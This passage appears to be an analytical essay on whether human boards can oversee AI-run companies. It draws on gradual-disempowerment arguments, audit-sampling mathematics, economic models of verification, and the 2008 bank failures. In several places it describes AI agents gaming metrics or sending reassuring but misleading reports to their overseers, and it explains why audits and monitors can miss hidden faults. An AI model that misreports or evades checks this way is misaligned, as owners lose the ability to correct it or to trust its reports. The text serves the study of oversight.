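Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about the economy, culture and the state. They expect strict human oversight to put firms at a significant disadvantage, perhaps enough to make them uncompetitive. They also doubt that close oversight would work, because AI labour is likely to be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to follow. This part of their argument does not depend on AI systems concealing anything.

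The size of the disadvantage would depend on the business. If a person's review adds a day to a steel order that takes six weeks to arrive, the company loses very little. A trading firm that waited a day before each trade would soon go out of business. Kulveit and colleagues treat the pressure as general, but they are forecasting it and have not measured it.

They also predict that firms and workers will stop investing in the human skills a task requires once they expect AI to take it over. This could hurt auditing quite early. Accountants learn to spot a suspicious contract partly by reading hundreds of ordinary ones, and if AI does that reading, fewer people will be able to check its work in ten years.

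Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people may still gain from economic growth through their shares while having less say in economic decisions. Shareholders in that position would have little reason to complain, and might not notice that they had lost the ability to check the companies they own.

### Two more favourable accounts

*Looking back from 2041* is a brief history of the automated corporation, written as if in that year, with a note at the end that it is not a prediction. In it, companies automate one workflow at a time. The first corporations with no human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks, but fully automated management becomes common over the next few years. Nearly every country still requires a human board of directors, although the directors increasingly leave their work to AI.

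The result is tolerable. Automated firms cause some harm and face large lawsuits, but on average they cause significantly less "litigateable harm" than the human-run firms they replaced. They still behave unethically, and sometimes illegally, on a significant scale. After scandals in 2036, the United States and the European Union make suppliers of AI services liable for helping their clients break the law. The main suppliers then refuse such work, while small ones accept it and go bankrupt when their clients are caught. Estonia experiments with automated regulators, which can examine firms more thoroughly than people could.

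The figure for harm is less reassuring than it looks, because a harm can lead to a lawsuit only if somebody notices it and can prove who caused it. If automated firms leave fewer witnesses and less usable evidence, lawsuits could become less common while harm stayed the same. The automated regulator is a stronger reason for hope because it would have access to the firm's records without working for the firm, though it would still need a way to check whether those records were accurate.

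The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a bolder claim in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies could review every change to the code and handle every negotiation. According to Patel, this would end the principal-agent problem inside the firm, the risk that people who act for someone else will pursue their own interests, and employees would work only for the company's profit. He was only 25% sure that the essay roughly described how such firms would work.

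Copying removes one kind of conflict, since identical managers have no rival departments to protect, but their goals may still differ from the shareholders'. If the original manager slightly misunderstands its task, 30,000 copies misunderstand it in the same way, and no colleague is likely to object. A company of copies also gives up the separation of roles that Fama and Jensen wanted.

Patel concedes much of this in a footnote. He expects the conflict between AI managers and outside shareholders to intensify, because the managers would suddenly know everything about the company while shareholders still knew roughly nothing. His essay therefore supports the view that an AI-run firm could be well coordinated, but it doesn't offer owners a better way to check the firm.

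### The argument in numbered steps

Taken together, the pessimistic accounts make roughly this argument about companies:

1. Competition rewards companies that let AI act without waiting for people.
2. AI's decisions then become too numerous, too fast or too hard to understand for people to examine directly.
3. People therefore judge a company by its results, and by reports and audits that AI systems produce.
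4. Training and competition favour AI systems whose results and reports look good, whether or not the company is doing what its owners want.
5. People can discover the difference only through evidence that doesn't depend on the systems they are checking, and such evidence gradually disappears.
6. Boards, auditors and owners therefore end up unable to tell a company that serves them from one that only appears to.

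The conclusion is much weaker than extinction, and it could be true of a company that happens to be serving its owners perfectly well.

The most doubtful claim is that independent evidence disappears. In Christiano's scenario this happens because machines build the sensors, and in Critch's because companies abandon ordinary banks. Neither shows that it must happen. A government could require companies to keep their cash at separate banks and let people count their stock, and it wouldn't need to understand how any AI system works to do so. Critch would reply that countries might compete to relax such rules. That is possible, but it is a claim about politics, and it doesn't follow from the difficulty of reading 10,000 contracts a day.

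### Three objections

Boards have never read most of what their companies produce, and Delaware law doesn't require them to. Patel points out that Google's chief executive already depends on filtered reports and dashboards, because nobody can follow everything done by about 200,000 employees. If shareholders can accept that, it isn't obvious why more contracts should make a company impossible to check.

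In a company run by people, employees lower down have read the contracts and can refuse an order, resign or talk to a regulator. An AI-run firm has few such people. It could restore some of this check fairly cheaply by paying a small team to investigate whatever the team chose and report directly to the board. So the objection is right that volume alone needn't stop a board from checking the company, provided someone independent can still examine its work.

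Christiano raised a different objection in the comments on Critch's post. An AI-run firm aligned with its shareholders, he argued, would also automate everything, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as possible. He asked when such a firm would start using its resources against its owners, and why its AI chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading. He thought Critch's story was dangerous only to the extent that the AI systems in it were misaligned.

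Critch answered that the board would already have told the AI to stop asking. In his scenario, the directors meet the AI regularly at first, and their corrections keep it close to what they want. But the meetings slow the company down, so the directors hold fewer of them, even if the AI warns that its decisions will suit them less well. Every board would like all companies to slow down together, but none will do it alone. Christiano was not persuaded. He considered a system that keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants to be a standard example of misalignment.

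Critch also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That calculation applies when one failure ruins everything, which isn't true of most companies. A firm that signs 10,000 contracts a day and gets 99.99% of them right signs one bad contract a day on average. It can probably survive that, unless a bad contract is large enough to bankrupt it.

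Another commenter suggested that the two men might really disagree about the cost of the meetings. Many boards would pay to correct the AI if a small team could do it in a couple of days, but few would if it took a large part of the effort that went into training the system.

Even if Christiano is right about aligned firms, directors still have to find out whether their own firm is aligned. A misaligned system could keep them happy by sending the same reassuring reports as an aligned one. His objection shows that owners might benefit from an AI-run firm, but not that they could confirm they were benefiting.

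Owners who ignore the reports and judge results can also be misled. Patel, following the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that planning inside a firm needs an outside measure of success, and that profit and loss provide a slow but unbiased one. The people in Christiano's story judge the factory by its results, but the factory fakes its revenue. Cash is harder to fake than profit, but a Ponzi scheme pays early investors real cash taken from later ones. Some financial firms before 2008 also reported good results while holding positions that later ruined them. Even accurate results can be incomplete, and another of Critch's readers noted that shareholders may gain from a rising share price while the company poisons the place where they live.

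Results are most useful when they are confirmed by someone outside the company who would lose something if they were wrong. A bank that confirms a balance may have to pay it out, so it has its own reason to keep correct books, whether people or AI systems run the bank. This protection would weaken if the bank and the company used the same AI model and it made the same mistake for both.

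## What mathematical and economic models say about checking

Long before companies used AI, auditors had more transactions than they could read, so they read a random sample. Sampling works better than most people expect when a firm has a very large number of transactions, but it works much less well when the checker doesn't understand the items in the sample.

### How many contracts an auditor has to read

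Suppose 5% of a company's contracts are faulty. A contract picked at random is sound with probability 0.95, so 59 random contracts are all sound with probability 0.95⁵⁹, which is just under 5%. An auditor who reads 59 random contracts and finds nothing wrong can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of the contracts are faulty. To say with the same confidence that fewer than 0.1% are faulty, the auditor must read 2,995 random contracts and find nothing wrong, because 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is also just under 5%.

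The total number of contracts doesn't appear in this calculation. A clean sample of 59 is equally good evidence whether the company signed ten thousand contracts or ten million. The same is nearly true of a clean sample of 2,995, although about 2,600 would be enough at the smaller company because the sample is such a large share of its contracts. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* uses almost the same figures. If an auditor can tolerate a 5% failure rate in a control and finds no failures in 60 items, the risk that the true rate is above 5% is acceptably low. Two failures may make that risk unacceptably high. According to the standard's appendix, the size of the population has "virtually no effect" on sample size unless the population is very small.

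An AI-run firm that signs 10,000 contracts a day signs 3.65 million a year. At 20 minutes each, one person could read 59 contracts in about 20 hours and 2,995 in about 1,000 hours, or half a working year. Reading all 3.65 million would take hundreds of full-time reviewers, as calculated earlier.

Sampling also works well for detecting a mistake that an agent keeps repeating. Suppose an agent got every contract wrong on one day of the year. A random sample of 59 contracts from the whole year would have a 15% chance of including at least one from that day, and a sample of 2,995 would almost certainly include one. But sampling doesn't ensure that the mistake is found quickly, because the auditor might not read the contract until months later.

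Random sampling can also miss rare faults. Among ten million contracts, a fault rate just below 0.1% still means nearly 10,000 faulty ones. If somebody plants a single fraudulent contract among the ten million, a sample of 2,995 has about a 0.03% chance of including it. The same size sample from ten thousand contracts would have a 30% chance, so the chance of including a single fraudulent contract depends heavily on the total number. Even if ten of the ten million contracts were fraudulent, the auditor would have to read about 2.6 million to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

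Auditors reduce this problem by examining the largest items individually and sampling the rest. That protects them against a huge false invoice, but not against the steel contract with the ruinous clause, because the accounts record it at the ordinary price of steel. A sample from the list of contracts also can't find one that an agent left off. The PCAOB's answer is to start from a source that would include the missing item, such as shipping documents or later cash payments. In an AI-run firm, that source would have to be one the agents can't edit.

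### When the checker doesn't recognise the fault

Financial auditors usually care more about the amount of money misstated than about the number of faulty entries. Many therefore use monetary-unit sampling, which gives each entry a chance of selection proportional to its dollar value. The auditor treats the accounts as a line of dollars, picks dollars at random and examines the entry each one belongs to. A $90,000 entry is 90 times as likely to be picked as a $1,000 entry.

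Let B be the total of the accounts and M the amount in entries that are entirely false. A random dollar lands on a false entry with probability M/B. The auditor then has to recognise the fault, with probability d, so one pick exposes a false entry with probability dM/B. If the picks are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − dM/B)ⁿ, which is very close to exp(−ndM/B) when M is a small part of B. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore:

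1 − exp(−ndM/B)

Take accounts of $1 billion, of which $10 million is false, and an auditor who makes 300 picks. Then nM/B is 3.

| Chance of recognising a false entry (d) | Chance of finding at least one in 300 picks | Picks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 300 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 600 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 3,000 |

If the company did a thousand times as much business and the same share of it was false, M/B and every figure in the table would stay the same. A drop in d, the auditor's ability to recognise faults, would lower the chance of detection. So when false entries add up to a significant share of the accounts, sampling is weakened more by entries the auditor can't understand than by the number of entries. The auditor can make up for a low d by checking more entries, which takes more work, but no sample is large enough if d is zero.

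The formula also assumes that each look is an independent chance to spot the fault, so it may overstate the chance of detection. Suppose d is 0.5 because half of all reviewers always recognise a certain fraud and the other half never do. If one reviewer examines the whole sample, the chance of detection is half of 95%, or about 48%, instead of 78%. No larger sample could raise it above 50%. A thousand AI reviewers built on the same model could detect little more than one would, because they could all miss the same fraud.

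The auditing standard largely assumes this difficulty away. In the version in force until 15 December 2026, the PCAOB says that good planning and supervision can make non-sampling risk negligible. The formula in its appendix assumes that this risk is negligible, and calculates the overall risk an auditor accepts as the product of four risks: that a material error arises, that the company's controls miss it, that the auditor's other tests miss it, and that the detailed sample misses it.

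For example, suppose an auditor accepts an overall risk of 5%, treats an error as certain to arise, and puts the chance that the agents' controls miss it at 50% and the chance that other tests miss it at 30%. The sample can then have a 33% chance of missing the error. If the controls and other tests are worthless, the sample can have only a 5% chance of missing it, which requires about 2.7 times as many picks in monetary-unit sampling with perfect recognition (d = 1). A fall in d from 1 to 0.1 requires ten times as many, so it would enlarge the sample more than losing all confidence in the agents' controls would.

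Software can remove sampling risk by reading every contract. When faults are rare, this can more than make up for poor accuracy. Suppose there is a single planted fraud among ten million contracts. Software that recognises only one such fraud in ten is still over 300 times as likely to find it as a perfect human reader with a sample of 2,995. The difficulty is that software also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of sound contracts, people have about 100,000 alarms to investigate, which at 20 minutes each would keep about 17 people busy for a year.

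### Faults that lie in the arrangement

Some faults lie in how contracts fit together, so a reader can't find them by reading the contracts one at a time, however well they understand each one. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) shows how a seller of financial products could exploit this.

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools many loans and pays its investors in a fixed order. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2019) gives an example with 100 mortgages that should each pay $1,000. Senior investors receive the first $85,000, and the next group receives anything between $85,000 and $95,000. The senior investors lose nothing unless more than 15% of the total goes unpaid, so their share can be much safer than the mortgages behind it.

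Suppose a seller offers many such products and knows that certain classes of loans are worthless. The senior shares barely suffer if the seller spreads these loans evenly across the products, but if the seller packs them into a few products, those products fail. Arora and colleagues call this a booby trap.

A small share of bad loans is enough to make a product built from loans fail. In the simplest version of the model, a good loan defaults half the time, a bad loan always defaults, and the product pays a fixed sum unless defaults pass a threshold. A product made of 2,500 good loans has 1,250 defaults on average, with a standard deviation of 25. If the threshold is 1,325 defaults, the product fails about 0.1% of the time. If the seller replaces 300 of the good loans with bad ones, the average rises to 1,400 defaults and the product almost always fails, even though 88% of its loans are good.

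The buyers in this model can see which loans went into every product, but they don't know which classes are bad. They have to look for any group of classes that turns up too often in any group of products. A buyer with unlimited computing power could try every possible group and would catch the seller, but there are far too many groups for a real buyer to try. The number of ways to choose 20 classes out of 1,000 has 42 digits.

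Making a puzzle is often much easier than solving it. Arora and colleagues give the example of multiplying 7,019 by 5,683, which takes a minute on paper, whereas somebody given only the answer, 39,888,977, would need much longer to recover the two numbers. Planting a booby trap is similarly easy. Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that no algorithm can find one in a practical amount of time when there are many products and the trap is the right size. An account in Mother Jones called the problem NP-complete, a label for problems believed to be hard in the worst case, but the result needs the stronger assumption that typical traps are also hard to find.

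How much the buyers lose depends on the product. For ordinary CDOs, whose losses rise gradually past the threshold, the bad loans can never cost the buyers more than they would have lost by buying the loans directly. If each class contains 100 loans, a buyer who can rule out a trap suffers very roughly 1% of that loss, and one who can't suffers 10%. All-or-nothing products can cost an ordinary buyer more than the bad loans were worth. The worst case is an all-or-nothing product built from other all-or-nothing products, where a trap can destroy nearly the whole payment.

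Honest sellers lose money too, because they have no simple way to prove there is no trap. In one example, a seller wants cash and values a dollar of loans at only 90 cents. If the seller sells the loans directly, buyers' suspicion costs about 6.2% of the portfolio's full value. Selling them as many CDOs cuts the cost to about 2.3% if the buyers have unlimited computing power, but raises it to 8.5% if they don't. Refusing to sell anything would cost 9%. Similarly, an honest AI-run firm that couldn't show investors it was sound might have a lower share price or pay more to borrow.

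Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their result describes what happens as the number of products grows very large, with simplified loans. They also think that faulty pricing models probably do explain the financial crisis. Zuckerman points out that the trap works only if each asset appears in several products, which is unusual for mortgages but common for credit default swaps (contracts that insure against a borrower's default). The model still works if buyers treat similar mortgages as one asset.

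Zuckerman's main reply is that the problem disappears if the seller can't choose the arrangement. Someone, perhaps a regulator, prescribes a pattern that spreads any small group of assets across many different products. The seller can still decide which loan goes in which position, but no choice concentrates the bad loans very much, and the buyer can easily check that the seller used the pattern. Random mixing is a weaker safeguard. If the seller mixes the loans with a code based on the current time, for instance, the seller can keep trying different times until one gives a profitable mix. The prescribed pattern doesn't improve the loans themselves, so if they are all worthless, the arrangement makes no difference.

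The buyers could also inspect some of the loans. In the example above, at least 12% of the loans in a trapped product are bad, so an expert who could recognise a bad loan would probably find several in a sample of 59. The trap is undetectable only to a buyer who can't tell good loans from bad, so it works only if d is close to zero.

For an AI-run firm, the result gives reason to doubt that a sufficiently powerful AI auditor could find every problem. An agent that writes millions of contracts might be able to arrange them so that each one looks acceptable but the combination is dangerous. If the assumption about hard problems is right, even a superhuman auditor would miss some of these arrangements. Nobody has shown that ordinary commercial contracts can hide such a pattern. A board worried about it could limit agents to a few standard contracts and set fixed rules for how the company combines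 them, which would take much less work than an endless search for traps.

### Inspecting only when the money doesn't arrive

Economists have also studied when checking is worth its cost. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers an investor who can't see what a business earned without paying for an inspection. If the investor must decide in advance which reports to inspect, the best contract looks like a loan. The business owes a fixed sum, and the investor inspects only if the business says it can't pay, then takes whatever the business has.

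Suppose the fixed sum is $100 and the business earned $150. It gains nothing by claiming to have earned $120, because it owes $100 either way. If it claims to have earned $60, the investor inspects and finds the $150. So the business has no reason to lie, and the investor pays for inspections only in years when the business earns less than $100.

In Townsend's model, investors inspect a firm only when it fails to pay, which is a more exact version of the idea that owners can judge a company by its results. This would suit an AI-run firm in one respect, because the number of inspections depends on how often the firm misses payments, not on how many contracts it signs. But the model assumes that an inspection always reveals the truth. Investors who inspect an AI-run firm after a missed payment may find records that nobody can interpret or that agents have falsified. Inspecting only after missed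 payments would also fail to catch a Ponzi scheme until its money ran out.

Townsend noted that random inspections could be cheaper still, because the chance of being inspected gives a business a reason to be honest even if most of its reports are never inspected. Suppose a manager gains $10,000 from an undetected lie and loses $90,000 from a detected one. Inspecting one report in ten is just enough to remove the expected gain from lying, because a 90% chance of gaining $10,000 balances a 10% chance of losing $90,000. If inspectors recognise only half of the lies in the reports they inspect, they have to inspect one report in five. If they recognise one lie in ten, they have to inspect every report. If they recognise fewer than that, even inspecting every report won't deter the manager.

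The penalty also has to matter to whoever decides whether to lie, and an AI agent has no $90,000 to lose. A company could penalise the people responsible for the agent, or the agent's developer could penalise it in training, as in Christiano's scenario, but neither is quite the same as fining a dishonest manager.

### When the boss is too busy to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. In the paper's model, a boss and a subordinate each work to find out which projects are good. If the boss learns enough, she chooses the project she prefers. Otherwise, she does better approving the subordinate's proposal than choosing blindly, as long as their interests are reasonably close.

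The subordinate therefore has real authority whenever the subordinate is informed and the boss isn't. Suppose the boss knows enough to judge 80% of decisions and the subordinate 90%, and whether one is informed about a decision doesn't depend on whether the other is. The subordinate then effectively makes 18% of the decisions (0.2 × 0.9). If the boss can judge only 1% of them, the subordinate's share rises to 89%. In both cases the boss can still reject any proposal, and the organisation chart is the same.

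Aghion and Tirole include overload and urgency among the things that give subordinates real authority, so their paper is a fair description of what volume and speed would do to a board. They think overload can also be useful. A boss with time to look into everything will often overrule her subordinates, which gives them less reason to look for good projects. She may do better to take on more subordinates than she can supervise, because they will know she can't interfere very often.

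This advantage probably matters less when the subordinate is an AI agent. Software doesn't normally put less effort into a proposal because people rejected the last one, although training could teach an agent to propose only what people tend to approve. An overloaded board of an AI-run firm would still lose control but might get little extra initiative from its agents. For the same reason, the board could overrule its agents more freely than it could overrule human managers, if it had enough time and knowledge.

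### A chief executive with an AI adviser

Human chief executives care whether the board might overrule or replace them. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, Ferreira and Li (2026) model this concern and examine what happens when the chief executive can consult AI instead of the board. The company in the model still has a human in charge, so it is quite different from an AI-run firm.

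Ferreira's post for ECGI, the European Corporate Governance Institute, gives the example of a chief executive considering an acquisition. In the past she might have asked experienced directors about the risks. If AI quickly gives her summaries and scenarios, she may consult the directors later or not at all, and they then see less of how she reached her decision.

In the model, the chief executive finds a deal and learns whether she can assess it herself. If she can't, the board can help, but asking reveals that she may not be very good at her job. A "tough" board will then replace her, while a "weak" one won't. The shareholders set her bonus, which she receives only if the deal succeeds, and choose how likely the board is to be tough, which Ferreira and Li treat as the board's independence.

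She will ask for help only if the better chance of a bonus is worth the risk to her job. Let w be the bonus, B the value she places on keeping her job, π the chance that the board is tough, and h the chance that the board's help leads to success. (Ferreira and Li write h as 1 − η.) She asks if:

hw + (1 − π)B ≥ B, which means π ≤ hw/B

Shareholders who want an honest chief executive may therefore have to accept a board that sometimes keeps a bad one. If AI can solve the problem with probability κ, the chief executive can expect to earn κw without telling the board anything, and the condition for her to inform the board becomes π ≤ (h − κ)w/B. To keep her informing it, shareholders have to make the board still friendlier.

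In the example that Ferreira and Li graph, the board's help succeeds 60% of the time, and before AI the best arrangement is a board with a 50% chance of being tough. If the AI adviser succeeds 20% of the time, the best chance of a tough board falls to about 28%. The chief executive is safer in her job but earns a smaller bonus, and in the model these effects exactly cancel out for her. The company's expected profit falls by only about 0.1%. The values are illustrative, not estimated from real companies, so the direction of the change matters more than its size.

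AI can also make the chief executive better at assessing deals herself. If she has the AI adviser and can also handle problems one and a half times as hard, the best chance of a tough board falls further, to about 23%. She now needs a smaller bonus to look for deals, but the smaller bonus gives her less reason to ask the board for help. The company's profit is still about 9% higher than with no AI at all, so shareholders in this model are better off even though their board is less likely to remove a poor chief executive.

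In the model, the chief executive never takes the AI adviser's answer instead of the board's, because the shareholders adjust the board until she prefers to ask the board. The board is weakened simply because she could use the AI adviser. Counting how often a chief executive consulted AI therefore wouldn't show whether a company had this problem.

Giving the directors AI helps only partly. If AI raised the success rate of the board's advice by 20 percentage points, which is also the AI adviser's own success rate, the best chance of a tough board would recover to about 42%, still below the original 50%. Ferreira thinks AI is likely to help chief executives more than directors, because chief executives use it every day and most independent directors work part-time.

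In the model, it makes no difference if AI helps the board discover deals that the chief executive kept quiet about, because the shareholders have already arranged things so that she would rather tell the board. Discovery would help if the board could prove that she had withheld information and her contract penalised her for it, but Ferreira and Li assume that strategic decisions are too complex for such a contract. They also assume that her use of AI is private. A company that logged her questions to its own AI system might have some of the missing proof, but the log would not include questions she asked a different system on her phone.

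The model's results also depend on the assumptions that the board decides whether to replace the chief executive before anyone knows how the deal turned out, and that the company can't promise her a large payment if it dismisses her. Ferreira and Li say that a capped payment wouldn't change the results much. Nobody has tested the model's predictions, which would be difficult because companies whose chief executives adopt AI usually adopt it elsewhere at the same time.

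The model also assumes that the board gives better advice than AI does. If AI became the better adviser, the chief executive would have no reason to ask even a friendly board for help. Ferreira and Li consider a related case in which AI becomes good at finding deals on its own. Beyond a certain point, shareholders stop paying the chief executive to look for deals, and her bonus and the board's monitoring both fall to their lowest possible levels. In an AI-run firm, the AI would probably both give better advice than the board and be past that point in finding deals. Directors could then no longer count on hearing about problems from someone who needed their advice.

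## Financial firms before 2008: inquiry reports and statistical studies

Directors of large banks were in a similar position before the financial crisis of 2008, even though people ran these banks. The directors saw only summaries of what the traders held and often didn't know what the summaries left out. After the crisis, investigators read the banks' records, questioned the executives and worked out who had known what.

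Inquiry reports can make a good warning look easier to recognise than it was. Investigators start from a loss and look back for warnings, which they nearly always find, but nobody investigates the warnings that came to nothing.

### What the banks held

A mortgage-backed security pools several thousand home loans and passes the borrowers' payments on to investors. Like the CDOs described in the previous section, it is divided into slices called tranches, which are paid in a fixed order. Banks struggled to sell the riskier tranches. According to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, they solved this problem by pooling the riskier tranches of many mortgage securities in a CDO and dividing that pool into new tranches. Rating agencies gave most of the new tranches their top grade, triple-A. The "super-senior" tranche was first in line for payment,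 and bankers thought it even safer than an ordinary triple-A security. Some CDOs, which traders called CDOs-squared, mostly bought tranches of other CDOs.

In *Rethinking the financial network*, a speech he gave as the Bank of England's director for financial stability, Haldane (2009) counted the pages a diligent investor would have had to read. The prospectus of a mortgage-backed security ran to about 200 pages. A typical CDO held 150 of these securities and had its own 300-page prospectus, for a total of 30,300 pages. For a CDO-squared that held tranches of 125 CDOs, Haldane arrived at more than a billion pages.

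That last figure is about 300 times too high. Haldane's formula multiplies by the 300 pages of the CDO prospectus instead of adding them. With the same inputs, the total is 125 × 30,300 + 300, or about 3.8 million pages, and fewer if the CDOs hold some of the same securities. At two minutes a page, reading 3.8 million pages would still take one person about 63 years of full-time work.

An investor could have checked a random sample of the mortgages instead, even though a CDO-squared could depend on as many as 94 million of them on Haldane's figures. A sample would have shown whether the loans were poor, but not whether they would fail together. The rating agencies assumed they wouldn't, and when house prices fell, borrowers defaulted across the country at once. Reading all 3.8 million pages probably wouldn't have exposed that assumption either, so the page count illustrates the volume of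 paperwork better than it explains the losses.

### Citigroup's super-senior holdings

By autumn 2007 Citigroup owned about $16 billion of super-senior tranches outright and was exposed to another $27 billion through liquidity puts and similar promises. A liquidity put lets the buyer of an asset return it to the seller if nobody else will buy it, so Citigroup might have to take back tranches it had already sold.

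On 15 October 2007 Citigroup told the public it had $13 billion of subprime exposure. Its board and the board's audit and risk committee received a figure of $55 billion, which included super-senior tranches and liquidity puts. Citigroup published the larger figure on 4 November. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) wrote to the bank's lawyer asking for an explanation of the discrepancy and the delay. In 2010 Citigroup paid $75 million to settle the SEC's charge that it had misled investors.

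The people at the top learned about the problem late. Robert Rubin, a director who had been Treasury secretary and co-chairman of Goldman Sachs, said he had not known of the CDO troubles until that autumn (Tavakoli, 2010, *Congress's FCIC Nearly Nailed Former Citigroup Executives to the Wall*). But the bank's risk managers had known about the holdings for some time. Barnes (2010) testified that they had set a limit on the total, including the puts, before the market turmoil of 2007.

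Telling the chief executive earlier probably would not have helped. Charles Prince, who held the job until November 2007, told the Commission that a report of $40 billion in triple-A securities on a $2 trillion balance sheet "would not in any way have excited my attention", according to HousingWire. The holding was only 2% of the bank's assets, but it equaled about a third of the roughly $120 billion of shareholders' equity that had to absorb any losses.

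A check lower down in the bank worked better. Richard Bowen, who supervised checks on the mortgages Citigroup bought from other lenders, warned its risk team as early as 2006, according to City A.M.'s *Citi tells how it lost $50bn*. He testified that more than 60% of those mortgages were defective. His warning was evidence about the kind of loan on which super-senior tranches depended, though it wasn't about the tranches themselves.

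On 14 February 2008, eight days before Citigroup published its 2007 annual report, a federal bank regulator warned the bank and its auditor, KPMG, that the risk managers had too little authority and that the board "had no effective oversight role". The letter also criticised how the bank valued its CDOs. The annual report included the new chief executive's personal assurance that the bank had control over its finances, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Bloomberg Reveals Citi's Deceptive Reporting* (2011) recounts.

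The main obstacle inside Citigroup was unintelligibility, though executives did not recognize it. They thought they understood triple-A securities, so they saw no reason to ask what was in them. The Delaware court that dismissed the shareholders' oversight claims treated this as a bad business judgment rather than a breach of duty.

### UBS and the positions that left the reports

UBS, a Swiss bank, held about $50 billion of super-senior tranches when the market turned in the summer of 2007. It had built many of the CDOs itself and kept the top tranches because they paid too little interest to attract outsiders. The bank's April 2008 report to shareholders, which Salmon quotes in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*, shows that UBS also bought $20.8 billion of the total from others. Its traders could borrow from the rest of the bank at very low rates, so even a small return left a profit,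 but they needed an enormous holding to make that profit worthwhile.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed UBS's own account of what went wrong. UBS wrote off $42.8 billion between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2008, about $21.7 billion of it on super-senior positions. According to the Commission, UBS did not know the extent or nature of its exposure until early August 2007.

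Senior managers had received plenty of reports before then, but the reports showed holdings on a net basis, so a position disappeared once a trader had bought protection for it. For one large group of super-seniors, the protection covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. If UBS held $1 billion of these tranches with 4% protection, the reports would show no position. If the tranches then lost 30% of their value, the protection would pay $40 million and UBS would lose $260 million.

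UBS also relied on value at risk, a statistical estimate of how much a portfolio might lose on a bad day. The triple-A rating made super-seniors look almost riskless in these calculations. Senior managers also used stress tests, which estimate the effects of a severe downturn, but staff had rejected harsher scenarios as unrealistic.

UBS approved these deals one at a time, sometimes only after it held the tranche. The Swiss Commission thought that a review of the whole activity might have led to a limit on the total. An AI-run firm could make the same mistake if one agent checked each contract against the rules but no person or agent was responsible for adding them up.

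Internal auditors examined the investment bank many times without warning about subprime securities. They did tell a risk committee that a triple-A CDO could lose value much more suddenly than a triple-A corporate bond, but the Commission found no evidence that anyone followed up. The committee ordered a study of whether the investment bank held risky positions like those that had caused losses elsewhere in UBS, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. Meanwhile, UBS's own analysts had published research on the deteriorating mortgage market. UBS's accounts list Ernst & Young as the outside auditor, but the Commission's public summary does not cover its work.

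UBS's computer systems struggled to keep up with the number of transactions and the flow of new products, but the difficulty of understanding its positions did more harm. The traders, the people who valued the positions and the people who controlled the risk all trusted the triple-A rating, and later checks repeated the error. The Commission found no evidence that risk managers had recognised the danger and ignored it. The bank's reports misled its managers, though apparently nobody intended them to.

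### Lehman's Repo 105

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, had bought too many assets with borrowed money, and in 2007 and 2008 its managers wanted it to look less indebted. They used a variant of the repurchase agreement, or repo, in which a bank sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later. Accountants normally treat a repo as a loan, so both the securities and the debt appear on the bank's balance sheet. If Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash, accounting rules allowed it to record a sale instead.

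Lehman made these deals just before the end of a quarter and used the cash to pay other debts, so its assets and debts both shrank. Seven to ten days later it borrowed again and took the securities back. Anton Valukas, a lawyer the bankruptcy court appointed to examine the collapse, found that the deals removed about $50 billion from the balance sheet at the end of each of the first two quarters of 2008, as Institutional Investor quotes him. For the second quarter, Lehman reported net assets of 12.1 times its capital, but the figure would have been 13.9 without the deals.

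The directors whom Valukas interviewed said they had never heard of Repo 105. Richard Fuld, the chief executive, said he had not known about it either, according to The Economist (2010). But Martin Kelly, the global financial controller, told Valukas that the deals had no substance and that their only purpose was to reduce the balance sheet. He said he had warned two successive finance chiefs that the bank's reputation would suffer if the public found out.

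Ernst & Young audited Lehman as well. Its lead audit partner told Valukas that the firm had known about the policy for many years but had not approved it, according to Accountancy Age's *Report claims E&Y knew about Repo transactions*. In June 2008 a Lehman executive, Matthew Lee, told the auditors about the $50 billion. The auditors spoke to the audit committee the next day but did not mention what Lee had told them.

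Ernst & Young argued in its defence that Lehman's accounts followed the rules. In a statement quoted in Accountancy Age's *E&Y “negligent” in Lehman audits, report claims*, the firm said its last audit covered the year to November 2007. The two $50 billion reductions therefore fell in quarterly reports, which an auditor reviews much less thoroughly than annual accounts. Valukas focused on what Lehman had failed to tell its investors. Compliance Week reports that he found "colorable" claims (strong enough to bring to court) against Fuld, three finance chiefs and Ernst & Young.

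This concealment was unusual because the individual records were accurate. The securities had changed hands, and the banks on the other side would have confirmed it, so matching every entry to its documents would have found nothing wrong. An outsider could have discovered the practice by comparing the balance sheet at the end of the quarter with the one two weeks later, or by asking why Lehman kept selling securities that it immediately bought back.

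An AI agent could do something similar without anyone planning a deception. If its instructions or training rewarded low debt on the last day of the quarter, it might learn to time transactions to reduce debt on that day. A board could make this harder by asking for daily averages and for figures on dates the board chose afterwards.

### AIG's credit default swaps

American International Group (AIG), an insurance company, sold credit default swaps on super-senior tranches, so it had to cover the losses if a tranche failed. ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011) reports that executives told the American inquiry they were growing worried by 2005 about how many subprime mortgages lay behind these swaps. AIG still sold another $36 billion of them that year. Between September 2005 and July 2006 it completed 37 deals, including one on a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) that was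 93% subprime.

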